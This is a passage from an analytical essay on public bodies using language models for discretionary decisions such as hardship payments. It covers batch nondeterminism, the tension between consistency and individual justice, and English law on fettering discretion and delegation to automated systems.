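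Batch-invariant software switches the effect off by adding the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests are present. With it, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with a first version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. CoRun instead fills each group of requests up to a fixed size while the model writes its answers, so that the sums are always split up in the same way.

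Such a mode doesn't make a model's output consistent if the model chooses its words partly at random. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this deliberate randomness, which a fixed setting can control, from variation caused by the computing batch. An office that wants repeatable verdicts has to address both.

Offices that run their own models can do so today. Those that rent one probably can't. *LLM-42* (2026) found that deterministic computing was substantially slower and suggested that this is why providers had largely kept it for debugging and verification. Offices that rent can still look for applicants whose result might depend on chance by deciding each application three times in its own prompt and sending the cases where the verdicts disagree to an official. The three decisions would cost about $20 per 1,000 applications at the prices above. This would find many of these applicants,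 but it would miss a woman if the model overlooked the funeral in her application all three times.

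## Consistency and justice in the particular case

An office that gives each application its own prompt and controls for randomness and rounding can give identical applications identical verdicts every time. But if its model fails to account for funerals, or its prompt instructs the model to ignore them, the office will also refuse every bereaved applicant with £1,400 in the bank. How bad that is depends on whether it matters more to treat like cases alike or to judge each person on her own circumstances and not by a generalisation, an ideal called particularised justice.

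### The argument for consistency

The argument for giving such decisions to one uniform system has three premises:

1. People whose cases are alike in every relevant way should get the same result.
2. When many officials share the work, the result often depends on who gets the file.
3. A single system applies the same standard to every file.

If all three hold, a uniform system removes a kind of luck that should not affect the decision. Courts also value a consistent policy, though they limit how rigidly an office may apply it.

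US asylum decisions provide evidence for the second premise. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, along with appeals. Clerks assign cases at random, so colleagues in the same building who each decide many claims from one country should see claims of about the same strength. Yet they granted asylum at very different rates.

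| Where | Applicants from | Difference between decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| One regional asylum office | China | Some officers granted no claims, others up to 68% |
| Miami immigration court | Colombia | One judge granted 5% of claims, another 88% |
| New York immigration court | Albania | One judge was about 19 times as likely to grant a claim as another |

The two most extreme judges in a large court will always look far apart, so the overall spread is more informative. Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average. In the regional office, the same was true of 60% of the officers who decided Chinese claims. For comparison, the researchers note that before federal sentencing guidelines took effect, judges' sentences differed by about 17%, or five months, and Congress thought that serious enough to legislate.

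If two judges see equally strong claims and grant shares g₁ and g₂ of them, at least a share |g₁ − g₂| of the applicants would win before one judge and lose before the other. For the two extreme Miami judges, that is at least 83 applicants in every 100. In the smaller models that Xie and Alanwar tested, new random batches flipped 11–22% of harm and grading decisions. This comparison favors the models, because it sets the most extreme pair of judges against ordinary pairs of batches. Still, an office that replaced such judges with a model could make outcomes depend much less on luck, even if it batched cases carelessly.

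Some variation between decisions is to be expected. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a later analysis by a research centre at Syracuse University, points out that asylum decisions vary because the merits of the cases do. Randomly assigning large numbers of cases evens out those differences between judges, but the judgements themselves remain difficult. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected officials to differ somewhat over whether an applicant was telling the truth. They recommended better training and more effective, independent appeals rather than quotas. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, whose response to the study appears in Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, thought that people may sometimes have to live with inconsistency.

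The third premise is weaker than it looks, because merely rewording the instruction can change some of a model's verdicts. A uniform standard can also be a bad one. If the Miami court had replaced all its judges with copies of the one who granted 5% of Colombian claims, the outcome would no longer have depended on which judge heard the case, but only about 5% of Colombian claims would have succeeded.

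The first premise also doesn't specify which similarities count. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, notes that some critics call the principle empty for this reason. Suppose two applicants each have £1,400 in savings, one for a funeral and the other for a holiday. They are alike under the savings limit but not in how much hardship they face. If the funeral is relevant, refusing both applicants treats unlike cases alike. Consistency therefore doesn't justify ignoring a decisive fact, though it does require an office that pays one bereaved applicant to pay the next as well.

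### The argument for particularised justice

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Every general rule gives the wrong result for some of the people it covers.
2. Nobody can list all of those people in advance.
3. A decision-maker owes each person attention to her own circumstances, particularly when a mistake would do her serious harm.

It concludes that the office should look at each applicant's own facts and be ready to depart from its rule.

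The first premise goes back to Aristotle. In a passage that Binns quotes, he wrote that there are things "about which it is not possible to pronounce rightly in general terms", and his example was human behaviour. His remedy was equity, which corrects the law when its general terms produce an unfair result. The idea passed into Roman law and later into the English Court of Chancery, which could give relief where the ordinary rules were too rigid.

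Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue for the second premise in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. If a decision-maker could identify a rule's exceptions beforehand, they could correct the rule for those people, so the exceptions that remain are the ones nobody has identified. Some people are exceptions because cases like theirs are rare in the data. Others are exceptions because the model is too simple, conditions have changed since its training, or the model doesn't receive the relevant fact. A computer science department that selects graduate students only by their grades and undergraduate subject will miss good applicants who learned the field at work. A hardship form has the same defect if it records how much an applicant has saved but not what the money is for.

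Strict rules also tend to move discretion elsewhere. Cen and Raghavan describe how American states adopted mandatory death sentences for some crimes in the 1970s, when mandatory sentencing was supposed to make punishment fairer and more consistent. Some juries refused to convict murderers because a conviction meant an automatic death sentence. Mandatory sentences also gave more power to prosecutors, who chose the charge without explaining their choices. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court required courts to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing a death sentence. Far less is at stake in a hardship payment, but a strict savings limit similarly gives the important choices to whoever writes the prompt and decides what counts as savings.

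### Does every judgement generalise?

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer questions whether particularised justice is possible. Schauer argues that statistically sound generalisations are often as accurate as individual assessments, and more efficient, and that even direct observation of a person involves inference from past experience. An official who reads the woman's letter and pays her is also generalising, perhaps from the beliefs that parents rarely invent a child's funeral and that money owed to an undertaker can't pay the rent. On this view, an "individual" decision just uses more categories than a crude one. *Generalizing Disability*, a review of the book, summarises Schauer's position as the claim that classification is inevitable and can be desirable.

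If Schauer is right, the office could write a longer rule that refuses anyone with more than £1,000 in savings unless the money is for a funeral, then add exceptions for rent deposits, urgent repairs and so on. But each added fact leaves fewer matching past cases to learn from. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a medical model that compares each patient with similar earlier ones. If it also compares height and weight at every age, it will find fewer patients who match. Suppose the hardship office has 10,000 past cases. Ten yes-or-no facts divide them into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, with fewer than ten cases in each on average. Twenty facts make more than a million groups, nearly all of them empty. Beyond some point, a more individual comparison rests on so little evidence that it may be less accurate than a cruder one.

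Even if every judgement generalises, it matters whether the decision-maker chooses the categories before or after seeing the case. A savings rule fixes them before anyone has read the letter, however many exceptions it lists. An official with discretion can decide which facts matter after reading it, and can give weight to one that nobody thought to list. She will rely on general beliefs when she does this, as Schauer shows, but her decision still differs from applying the rule. Liu and Liang (2021) offer a more direct reply. They defend the view that respect for individuality requires individualised evidence, against critics who see no fundamental difference between such evidence and statistics about a group.

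A language model might be able to make this second kind of decision. Cen and Raghavan observe that most data-driven rules have fixed inputs, while a judge who learns that a defendant has dependants can take the new fact into account. Their observation fits a system that turns a form into a score, but a language model can process a whole letter, including facts that its instructions don't cover. Whether it can act on those facts depends largely on what the instructions permit, and the office would have to test whether it does so reliably.

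### What treating someone as an individual can mean

If everyone generalises, treating a person as an individual can't mean avoiding generalisations about her. In 2011 the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a definition that allows for them. It says that we treat someone as an individual only if our treatment of her is "informed by all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available". Munch and Knudsen quote and criticise this definition in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. Under this definition, the hardship office may use savings as evidence that a person can manage without help, as long as it also considers what she wrote about those savings.

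Munch and Knudsen test the definition on a head of admissions who discards a college application because the applicant's name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. The definition can explain what went wrong if better evidence about the applicant, such as his CV, was reasonably available. It may also require more of an office that uses AI. An official with 1,000 files might reasonably say that she had no time to read every letter to the end, but a model can process all the letters for a few dollars, so more of the information in them is reasonably available.

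The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson objects that this definition turns a particular way of wronging a person into a general duty to be careful with evidence. His *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) separates two senses of "treating people as individuals". In the thin sense, it means making detailed, case-by-case decisions, as the football manager Harry Redknapp did when he set training regimes player by player, or as a town does when it tests every dog for safety instead of banning certain breeds. The thick sense concerns respect, which was missing for a patient who wished that her doctor "treated me as an individual and not as my weight". She complained mainly that the doctor acted as if her weight were all there was to her, and less that the doctor had overlooked some information.

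Eidelson argues that respecting someone's individuality requires taking due account of what her self-defining choices reveal, because individuality matters morally as part of a person's capacity to shape her own life. It never requires ignoring other true and relevant facts. Eidelson (2013) similarly argues in *Treating People as Individuals* that the duty is compatible with generalising. Munch and Knudsen reply that individuality and autonomy differ, since someone who wrongfully locks a person up disregards her autonomy, but not obviously her individuality. They propose treating people as agents of the appropriate kind, which sometimes means recognising that they act as members of a group.

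For the hardship office, Eidelson's account seems too narrow. The woman in case 412 chose to keep £1,400 for her son's funeral, and that choice reveals something about her. If a burst pipe had destroyed her bed instead, her need would not reflect any choice of hers, but the office should still consider it. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition covers both cases, so it is the better guide to what the office must take into account. Eidelson's account better explains why the woman might feel insulted by "refuse: savings above limit" even if the refusal were correct. Eidelson treats respect as an attitude, and it is doubtful that a model has attitudes. But the people who set up the system chose whether applicants' explanations would count, and that choice can show respect or a lack of it.

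### Human judgement as the remedy

In machine learning, "individual fairness" requires a system to give similar outcomes to people who are similar in ways relevant to the task. The term is easily confused with particularised justice, but Binns points out that individual fairness is a form of consistency, because everyone with the same recorded features gets the same result, whether or not that result is right.

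Binns locates individual justice in human judgement instead. A person in the loop may be able to consider information that the algorithm leaves out and reason about mitigating circumstances in ways that it can't. The disparities among asylum judges are a reason for caution. Officials can attend to the particular case, but they can also apply their own fixed rules to it, and the previous case may affect their decision. The best defence of human judgement is the more modest claim that an official with the whole file and the authority to make an exception can correct a mistake that the system would repeat indefinitely. She loses that advantage if she sees only the model's one-line reasons, because she then has less information about the applicant than the model was given.

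The same office could pursue both ideals. The model could apply the savings limit and flag every letter that gives a reason to depart from it, and officials could decide the flagged cases. They would probably still disagree about some of them, so some outcomes would depend on which official decided the case. The office would accept that luck in order to stay open to exceptions, but would limit it to cases where the rule is doubtful. The arrangement would still fail the woman in case 412 if the model missed the last paragraph of her letter.

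### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a legal right to be considered as a possible exception to a rule. A decision-maker could not presume that a rule suits a person just because it is accurate on average. Before applying the rule in a way that harms someone, the decision-maker would have to take due care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception. How much care is due would depend on three factors.

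Individualisation is how much of the relevant information about the person the rule uses. Uncertainty is what remains in doubt, partly because of missing information that the office could ask for and partly because of things nobody can know yet. The more harm a decision could do, the less uncertainty is acceptable. In an extreme example, a rule predicts at birth whether a baby will one day commit murder. Even if the rule used every fact available, nobody should confine the baby for life because of its prediction, since so much of what will shape the child's conduct hasn't happened.

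A short calculation shows how harm and uncertainty trade off. Let q be the probability that refusal is the right decision for this applicant, H the cost of wrongly refusing her, and G the cost of wrongly paying her. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − q)H, and paying has an expected cost of qG. Refusing is therefore better only if

q > H/(H + G).

If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, the office should refuse only when it is more than 90% sure that refusal is right. If it is 30 times as bad, the office needs to be about 97% sure, so a rule that is right 95% of the time isn't good enough on its own. The office also has to use the probability for this particular applicant. Refusal may be right for 95% of people with £1,400 in savings, but for very few of those in that group who are about to spend the money on a funeral.

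In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court had consulted a risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis, and the company that produced the score kept its method secret. Loomis argued that this infringed his right to an individualised sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning in part that using gender made the tool more accurate and that Loomis could have checked the information about himself. Cen and Raghavan criticise the court for relying on average accuracy, arguing that accuracy across many defendants didn't establish that the score was suitable for Loomis.

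Cen and Raghavan argue that the right guarantees appropriate consideration, and that nobody can cancel a decision merely by invoking it. This is their answer to the objection that everyone who is refused will claim to be an exception. A careful decision can respect the right and still be wrong. A judge who sentenced people by flipping a coin would violate it even when the coin gave the correct sentence. Where little is at stake, a cursory check may be enough.

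That answer is convincing, but it leaves the office with difficult choices. Cen and Raghavan refer readers to other work for ways of measuring harm. Their advice to err towards less harm when uncertainty is too high is easiest to follow when a mistaken grant does little harm to other people. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues warn that successful false asylum claims reduce public support for admitting genuine refugees. In a hardship fund that can run out, a doubtful payment in June may leave nothing for a strong claim in February. G is then quite large, and the office has to decide its size before it can say how sure it needs to be.

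### When one rule keeps failing the same people

A rule that is right in 95% of 10,000 cases gives the wrong result for 500 people. These may or may not be the same 500 people each time, depending on whether a person or an AI system decides the cases.

Suppose that all 10,000 applicants should receive a payment, but the office, following its rule, refuses the 500 whose savings are already committed to something urgent. If those 500 apply again with the same facts, the office refuses them all again. Now suppose a varied group of officials decides instead, and they are less accurate overall. Each official has a 60% chance of refusing any one of those 500 and a 5% chance of refusing any one of the other 9,500. A refused applicant can apply again to a different official, who decides independently.

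| People still without a payment | One uniform rule | Varied officials |
|---|---|---|
| After one decision | 500 | 775 |
| After two decisions | 500 | 204 |
| After three decisions | 500 | 109 |

The officials make 55% more mistakes than the rule at the first decision, but after three decisions they have left far fewer people without a payment. An office that compared only first decisions would choose the rule.

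The example favours the officials in several ways. Real officials share training and prejudices, so their mistakes overlap more than the example assumes. Many people give up after one refusal, perhaps especially those in the greatest difficulty. Repeated chances also help people who should not be paid. If an official wrongly pays such a person 5% of the time, three attempts raise the chance of a wrongful payment to about 14%. But whatever the exact figures, a second decision is useful only if it can differ from the first, and a uniform system that receives the same facts and instructions will normally give the same answer.

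The problem grows when many organisations use the same system. Cen and Raghavan describe a job applicant who is overlooked by one employer after another because a popular hiring algorithm underrates them. Human recruiters also make mistakes, but more varied ones, so a CV that one recruiter dislikes may appeal to another. In welfare, the error may even reinforce itself if agencies train later systems only on the people they chose to help, because the training data then lack any record of how the people they refused would have fared with help.

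A single employer with a poor screening tool may not wrong the candidates it rejects, if it doesn't discriminate or break a promise to them. It mostly harms itself by losing good staff, and the candidates can apply elsewhere. But if most employers use the same tool, the people it rejects lose nearly all their chances of work, and exclusion on that scale needs a justification. There is no justification when the tool rejects good candidates because of an accidental pattern in its training data. Even if the tool serves employers well, that may not justify shutting the same people out of a whole industry. Competition among suppliers is only a partial solution, because systems trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

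A public office already has less room for this kind of arbitrariness, because it must use its powers for their proper purpose. It may also be the only place an applicant can go. If the hardship office refuses the woman in case 412, she can't take her application to a competing council, so one office's rule can exclude her completely.

One possible remedy is to keep several equally accurate models and choose among them at random for each case. Suppose that ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One model picks all of them except Alice, and another picks all except Juan, so each is right about 999 people. If every employer used the first model, Alice would never get an interview. If each employer chose between the two at random, she and Juan would each have an even chance of an interview every time they applied. The drawback is that two identical applications can get different results.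 That may be acceptable when nobody knows who the exceptions are. But once the hardship office learns that its rule fails people who are saving for funerals, it should change the rule rather than decide their cases at random.

Cross-case contamination is a poor substitute for the lottery, although it too could let an applicant refused in one batch succeed in the next. Whichever model the lottery picks judges Alice on her own application, and every candidate faces the same draw. In a shared prompt, the woman's chance depends partly on 24 other people's finances and the order in which they appear. Contamination also doesn't reliably help exceptional cases, because a model that strictly applies the savings limit will refuse her in every batch.

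It also makes decisions inconsistent. Two women with the same savings and the same funeral bill can get different answers because their applications went into different batches. Supporters of strict rules and supporters of generous exceptions would disagree about whether the office should pay them, but neither would have a reason to pay only one.

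## The rule against fettering discretion

English administrative law allows a public body with discretion to adopt a policy, and usually expects the body to follow it, but the body must stay open to reasons for departing from it. A body that refuses to consider such reasons fetters its discretion, and a court can quash (set aside) its decision. Judges developed this rule in cases about wharves, lorries, gravel and gas cylinders, so applying it to an AI system takes some inference.

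### How the courts developed the rule

The modern test comes from the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), which built on a 1919 case. In that case, the company Kynoch applied to the Port of London Authority for permission to build a deep-water wharf on its land beside the Thames. The Authority refused because Parliament had given it the duty of providing such facilities itself. The court upheld the refusal because the Authority had first considered Kynoch's application fully on its merits.

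Lord Justice Bankes drew the distinction that later courts have relied on. A body may adopt a policy, tell an applicant what it is, hear him, and then refuse him unless his case is exceptional, but it may not decide in advance to refuse to hear any application of a particular kind, whoever makes it, because that would be refusing to use its discretion at all.

*Merchandise Transport* (1962) concerned a body's own past decisions. The company wanted to move 112 vehicles from a C licence, for carrying a firm's own goods, to an A licence, for carrying anybody's goods for payment. The vehicles had carried goods only for the furniture maker Harris Lebus, according to Commercial Motor's *The Industry's "Partial Victory"* (1961). The licensing authority refused, but the Transport Tribunal reversed the refusal. Commercial Motor's *Merchandise C-to-A Switch Reversed by Court of Appeal* (1961) reported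 that the court ruled the tribunal wrong in law and indicated that a more limited B licence would have been more appropriate. Lawyers remember the case for the principle, quoted by Sales, that an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". A hardship office that retrieves past decisions can therefore use them as guidance, but it can't let them settle application 412 without considering how that application differs.

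In *Lavender* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel from good farmland and appealed to the Minister of Housing. He dismissed the appeal under a policy of refusing to release such land for mineral working whenever the Minister of Agriculture objected. The High Court quashed his decision. He could have given the objection great weight, but his policy made it conclusive, so the Minister of Agriculture had in effect decided the appeal.

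*British Oxygen* is the case closest to the hardship office. A 1966 statute provided that the Board of Trade "may" make grants towards new industrial plant. The company had spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, but the Board had a rule against grants for items costing less than £25. At the standard rate of 20%, the company would have received about £800,000. It argued that the Board could not bind itself with such a rule, and that the price of a single cylinder was a poor reason to refuse a company that bought so many.

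The company lost this argument because the officials had carefully considered everything it had to say. Lord Reid saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. A large authority that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have a policy precise enough to be called a rule, and he had no objection to that as long as the authority is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It need not hold an oral hearing.

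The test therefore requires an authority to be willing to listen, but not to make exceptions at any particular rate. British Oxygen's arguments were considered carefully, and it still did not get a grant. Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result but thought it "somewhat pointless" for officials to consider applications that their policy already ruled out, although people could still ask them to change the policy.

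His doubt has some force when an applicant only disagrees with the rule, since letters objecting to a £25 limit are much alike. The woman in case 412, however, has a fact about her own circumstances that the £1,000 savings limit doesn't address, and she may not object to the limit itself. An office that stopped reading letters from everyone above the limit would save time on hopeless applications, but it couldn't tell which applications were hopeless.

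### The duty to follow a policy

An applicant can also complain that an office failed to follow its policy. In *Lumba* (2011), the Home Office's published policy was a presumption in favour of releasing foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and were awaiting deportation, but officials were applying an unpublished policy of detaining almost all of them. The Supreme Court held that the detention was unlawful but awarded the two claimants only £1 each, because the Home Office could and would have detained them lawfully anyway.

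In *Mandalia* (2015), a student applying to extend his stay had to show that he had held enough money for 28 consecutive days, but his bank statement covered only 22. Internal guidance told caseworkers to ask for missing evidence in such cases, but the Home Office refused him without asking. The Supreme Court held the refusal unlawful. Sales explains that a person can have a right to have their application decided under the policy the state has adopted. This right is related to, but distinct from, the doctrine of legitimate expectations, which can hold public bodies to their promises.

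After an investigation into tobacco prices, the Office of Fair Trading repaid one company's penalty because it had mistakenly assured the company that it would benefit if others appealed successfully. In *Gallaher* (2018), Gallaher sought the same treatment and lost in the Supreme Court. The court held that equal treatment is an aspect of rationality and not a separate principle of administrative law, as Carter explains in *Public and regulatory*. An authority should treat cases alike unless it has a valid reason to distinguish them. In *Against Consistency as a Ground of Review*, Foran (2020) suggests that it might have been more accurate to say that no concrete rule demands consistency, even if a general principle does. In *The Cornerstone of Our Law* (Foran, 2022), he argues that the law does not need a separate ground of review based on consistency.

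These cases largely reconcile consistency with attention to individual merits. If the hardship office's policy lists funeral costs as an exception, the woman can insist that the office apply it. If the policy doesn't mention them, she can ask for an exception, and the office must genuinely consider her request. But if the office once mistakenly paid somebody who had £1,400, she has no right to have the mistake repeated.

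A Canadian case shows that even a sympathetic policy can fetter discretion. In *Kanthasamy* (2015), a teenager from Sri Lanka asked to stay in Canada under a power to grant exceptions on humanitarian and compassionate grounds. Under official guidelines, decision-makers were to look for "unusual and undeserved or disproportionate hardship". The officer accepted that the teenager had post-traumatic stress disorder but gave this little weight, partly because he hadn't shown that he could not get treatment in Sri Lanka. The Supreme Court of Canada set the decision aside. Most of the judges thought the officer had treated the guideline's adjectives as thresholds and weighed the facts one at a time instead of together.

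*British Oxygen* focuses on whether the authority listened. The Canadian court looked more closely at what the officer did with the facts after listening. Its approach would be more useful against a system that mentions the funeral in its output but refuses the payment because funerals are "not exceptional", when the only statutory test is whether the applicant is in financial difficulty.

### Where an AI system could fetter discretion

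How these principles apply to an AI system is largely a matter of inference. The fetter could be in at least four places.

The written instructions are the easiest to examine. A prompt such as "refuse everyone with savings above £1,000, without exception" does what Bankes said an authority may not do. Adding a list of permitted exceptions would help the people on the list, but if the model must refuse everyone else, it is still applying a fixed rule. A safer prompt would state the limit, explain its purpose, and tell the model to refer any reason for an exception to someone who can grant one.

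The prompt also has to match what the office tells the public. If the office promises on its website to consider every application on its merits, but the prompt contains an absolute limit, then the prompt is an unpublished policy that contradicts the published one. Such a contradiction was a large part of the problem in *Lumba*. A contractor who tightens the wording to make the model's answers more uniform could create this problem without anyone at the office deciding to change the policy.

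A score threshold can fetter discretion less obviously. The model might rate each applicant's need from 0 to 100, with software refusing everyone below 60. *British Oxygen* shows that a numerical threshold is not unlawful in itself. But if nobody can grant a payment to an applicant who scores 58, whatever she says, the threshold has become the rule, even though the office could say it listened because the model read her whole letter before scoring her. The threshold is also harder to argue against than the £25 limit. British Oxygen knew the limit and could explain why it made no sense for cylinders, whereas an applicant who learns only that she scored 58 doesn't know what to address.

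The application form can prevent the office from hearing about an exception. If it asks how much a person has in savings but leaves no space to explain them, the woman can't mention the funeral, and neither a better model nor a more attentive official would help. The office might answer that she can write in after a refusal. Lord Reid left authorities free to choose how they listen, so that could be enough if the office tells her she can write and the person who reads her letter can change the result. It would be a weak answer if her letter went back through the same system with the same form.

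Finally, an official may sign every recommendation as a matter of course, even if the instructions allow exceptions and the form has plenty of space. The model is then in effect the decision-maker, as the Minister of Agriculture was in *Lavender*. Sales suggests that using a system could be lawful if the official can show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data.

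A perfect record of agreement doesn't prove that she failed to do this. If a careful official would overturn one recommendation in 50, 1,000 agreements in a row would be practically impossible. If she would overturn only one in 1,000, a run that long would occur more than a third of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The record is hard to interpret without some idea of how often the model is wrong. A court would also want to know what the official had in front of her and how long she spent on it.

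### Fixed rules and models that read letters

Sales's November 2025 lecture contains the most direct explanation by a senior UK judge of why automation might fetter discretion. He describes systems that apply rigid criteria and respond to inputs with predetermined outcomes. Drawing on the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, he says courts may find such systems inappropriate for powers that need case-by-case judgement, or for policies that are likely to need exceptions. Citing another scholar, Marion Oswald, he adds that an official must not refuse to consider relevant factors that the algorithm was not trained on.

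A language model that reads the woman's whole letter is a different kind of system. The table sets Sales's concerns against both.

| Concern | System that applies fixed rules to a form | Language model that reads the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid criteria fix the outcome in advance | Yes, unless the rules send unusual cases to an official | Depends on the instructions |
| An applicant has a relevant fact that nobody anticipated | The system can't receive it | The model can process it, but may give it no weight |
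| The decision needs a judgement, such as whether someone is "of good character" | The system can't make it | The model can attempt it, and the office has to test how well |
| The official relies on the output without thinking | Possible | Possible, and written reasons may make it more tempting |
| The applicant has an interest in a human being listening to her | Not met without a human | Not met without a human |

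Much of the objection about rigidity does not apply to language models. Sales himself thinks that AI might let the state "see" citizens more clearly and move away from rules that treat whole categories of people alike. He remarked that AI is not well suited to evaluative judgements "at the moment", but a year later that is partly out of date.

A system that can respond to an unexpected fact may still do so for bad reasons. The models that Yao and colleagues tested were not rigid, since the recorded decisions on other cases strongly affected their verdicts. But this flexibility does not serve the purpose of the rule against fettering, which is to let an applicant's own reasons change the result.

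A deeper disagreement concerns what it means for an authority to listen. On one view, the office listens if the funeral can change the decision. A model could meet that standard, and the office could check this by rerunning the case without the paragraph about the funeral. On another view, a person with the power to decide has to turn their mind to the funeral. Sales leans towards this second view, saying that a body with a discretion must put its mind to the decision. He quotes the Australian scholar Matthew Groves, who describes proper consideration and open-mindedness as "human responses". If that view is right, no test result could show that a model working alone had exercised the discretion.

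The first view seems to better explain what the *British Oxygen* test protects, since an applicant gains little from an official who considers her letter but could never act on it. The second view has more support in the wording of the cases, all of which concerned human decision-makers.

### Who has the power to decide

Even a model that weighs every letter perfectly may not be allowed to make the decision. When legislation gives a power to a particular person, that person must generally exercise it personally. But in *Carltona* (1943), a case about the wartime requisition of a factory, the Court of Appeal accepted that officials may act for a minister, because no minister could make every decision taken in their name and the minister remains answerable to Parliament for those decisions.

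The first of those reasons seems to apply even more strongly to software that can decide 1,000 cases in minutes. It is less clear that the second applies, because an official can explain to the minister why she refused an application, while a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Sales says that nobody can simply assume that *Carltona* extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person also allows delegation to a machine. Councils have a further difficulty, because the Local Government Act 1972 lets them arrange for a committee, an officer or another council to carry out their functions, and a language model is none of these.

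A machine's output may not even count as a decision. In the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer received a letter that appeared to accept about A$839,000 in full settlement of his debt, including interest. An official had entered some details into a computer system, which generated the letter, and had not checked it. The taxpayer paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest, because a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and nobody had done so. The third judge disagreed and thought the law had to adapt to how government now makes decisions.

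*Pintarich* does not bind English courts, but it shows that requiring a decision to involve a human mind can hurt the citizen. If the woman paid the undertaker in reliance on a message from the hardship office's model that she would receive £1,400, the office might later say that no one had decided to pay her.

Trying to avoid one of the two legal problems can make the other worse. If the office gives the model an absolute rule, it risks fettering the discretion. If it tells the model to depart from the rule whenever the facts justify it, the model is exercising the discretion, and the question of delegation becomes more serious. The obvious solution is Sales's suggestion that AI serve as an aid and raise "red flags" for an official to consider in detail.

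That arrangement depends on how well the model flags cases. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 applicants have savings above the limit, that 30 of them give a good reason for an exception, and that the model flags 27 of the 30. The official considers those 27 with an open mind and signs the other 273 refusals in bulk, so nobody who could make an exception considers the three good reasons that the model missed. The office could fairly say that it was willing to listen and that junior staff have always sorted the post. The three applicants could reply that the model made the final decision in their cases. A court might find it easier to avoid the argument about fettering and delegation and hold that the office overlooked something relevant.

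### Other applicants' facts as irrelevant considerations

An official making a discretionary decision must legally consider some matters, must ignore others, and may consider the rest. The statute determines which matters fall into each category, sometimes expressly but often by implication. If a court concludes that she considered something she had to ignore, it can quash her decision.

A randomly chosen neighbour's savings seem irrelevant. The test under the hardship statute is whether this woman is in financial difficulty, and another applicant's empty bank account is no evidence about that. The office may consider the balance of the fund or its own past decisions, but neither makes her neighbours' finances relevant.

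Proving that they did count is harder. A court would normally look at the reasons for the decision, and "refuse: savings above limit" doesn't mention any neighbours. The woman would need experimental evidence, such as the results of running her application again in other batches and by itself. Sales expects courts to need more expert evidence of this kind, and suggests that where there are signs of a systemic problem, the authority should have to explain how its system works. A court must also normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same anyway. If the model refuses her application every time it processes it alone, showing that it also processed other people's files may not help her.

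The argument has to change again when the order of the cases causes a flip, as it did for most of the flips that Xie and Alanwar analysed. It would be strange to call the order a "consideration", because no one could weigh it for or against an applicant, so irrationality is a more natural complaint. Under *Gallaher*, a decision-maker needs a valid reason to give different answers to two applicants with the same facts, and their positions in a file can't be one.

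The office's best reply is that courts don't quash a refusal merely because a different official might have granted the payment. Reasonable people can disagree about a borderline case, so either answer may be lawful. But courts leave that room for judgements about the case, and a difference caused by the order of a list probably doesn't deserve the same protection, though no authority cited here settles the point.

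The related duty to make reasonable inquiries may prove more practical. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, an education secretary ordered a council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools because he doubted it could select pupils in time. He had not found out whether it could do so without the teachers' cooperation. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that when AI materially influences a decision, those steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

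Huq accepts that the existing standard is lenient. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, although information matters more when the discretion is wide. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig would make the duty more demanding where AI contributes significantly. Even on the lenient standard, an office that puts 25 applicants in each prompt would find it increasingly awkward to admit that it never checked whether they affect one another's results. Running all 1,000 applications again separately would cost it about $7. Sales adopts Oswald's list of matters for courts to examine, which includes the system's performance in live use. If the live system works in batches, accuracy measured on single cases is little evidence of that performance.

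### Reform is at an early stage

The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, has taken up these questions. Its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) describes a legal framework for automated public decisions as arguably the most significant current challenge in public law. It says it is unsettled whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. The project will begin by identifying important systems across government and the legal barriers to their use. It may lead to a general statute, reforms for particular departments or a guide to good practice.

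The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists the project among 20 under way in April 2026 but gives no date for its report. A connected project on how public bodies review their own decisions is on hold, according to the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The New Zealand Law Commission plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by the middle of 2028. Its review covers systems that recommend decisions or sort cases for officials, as well as those that make the final decision.

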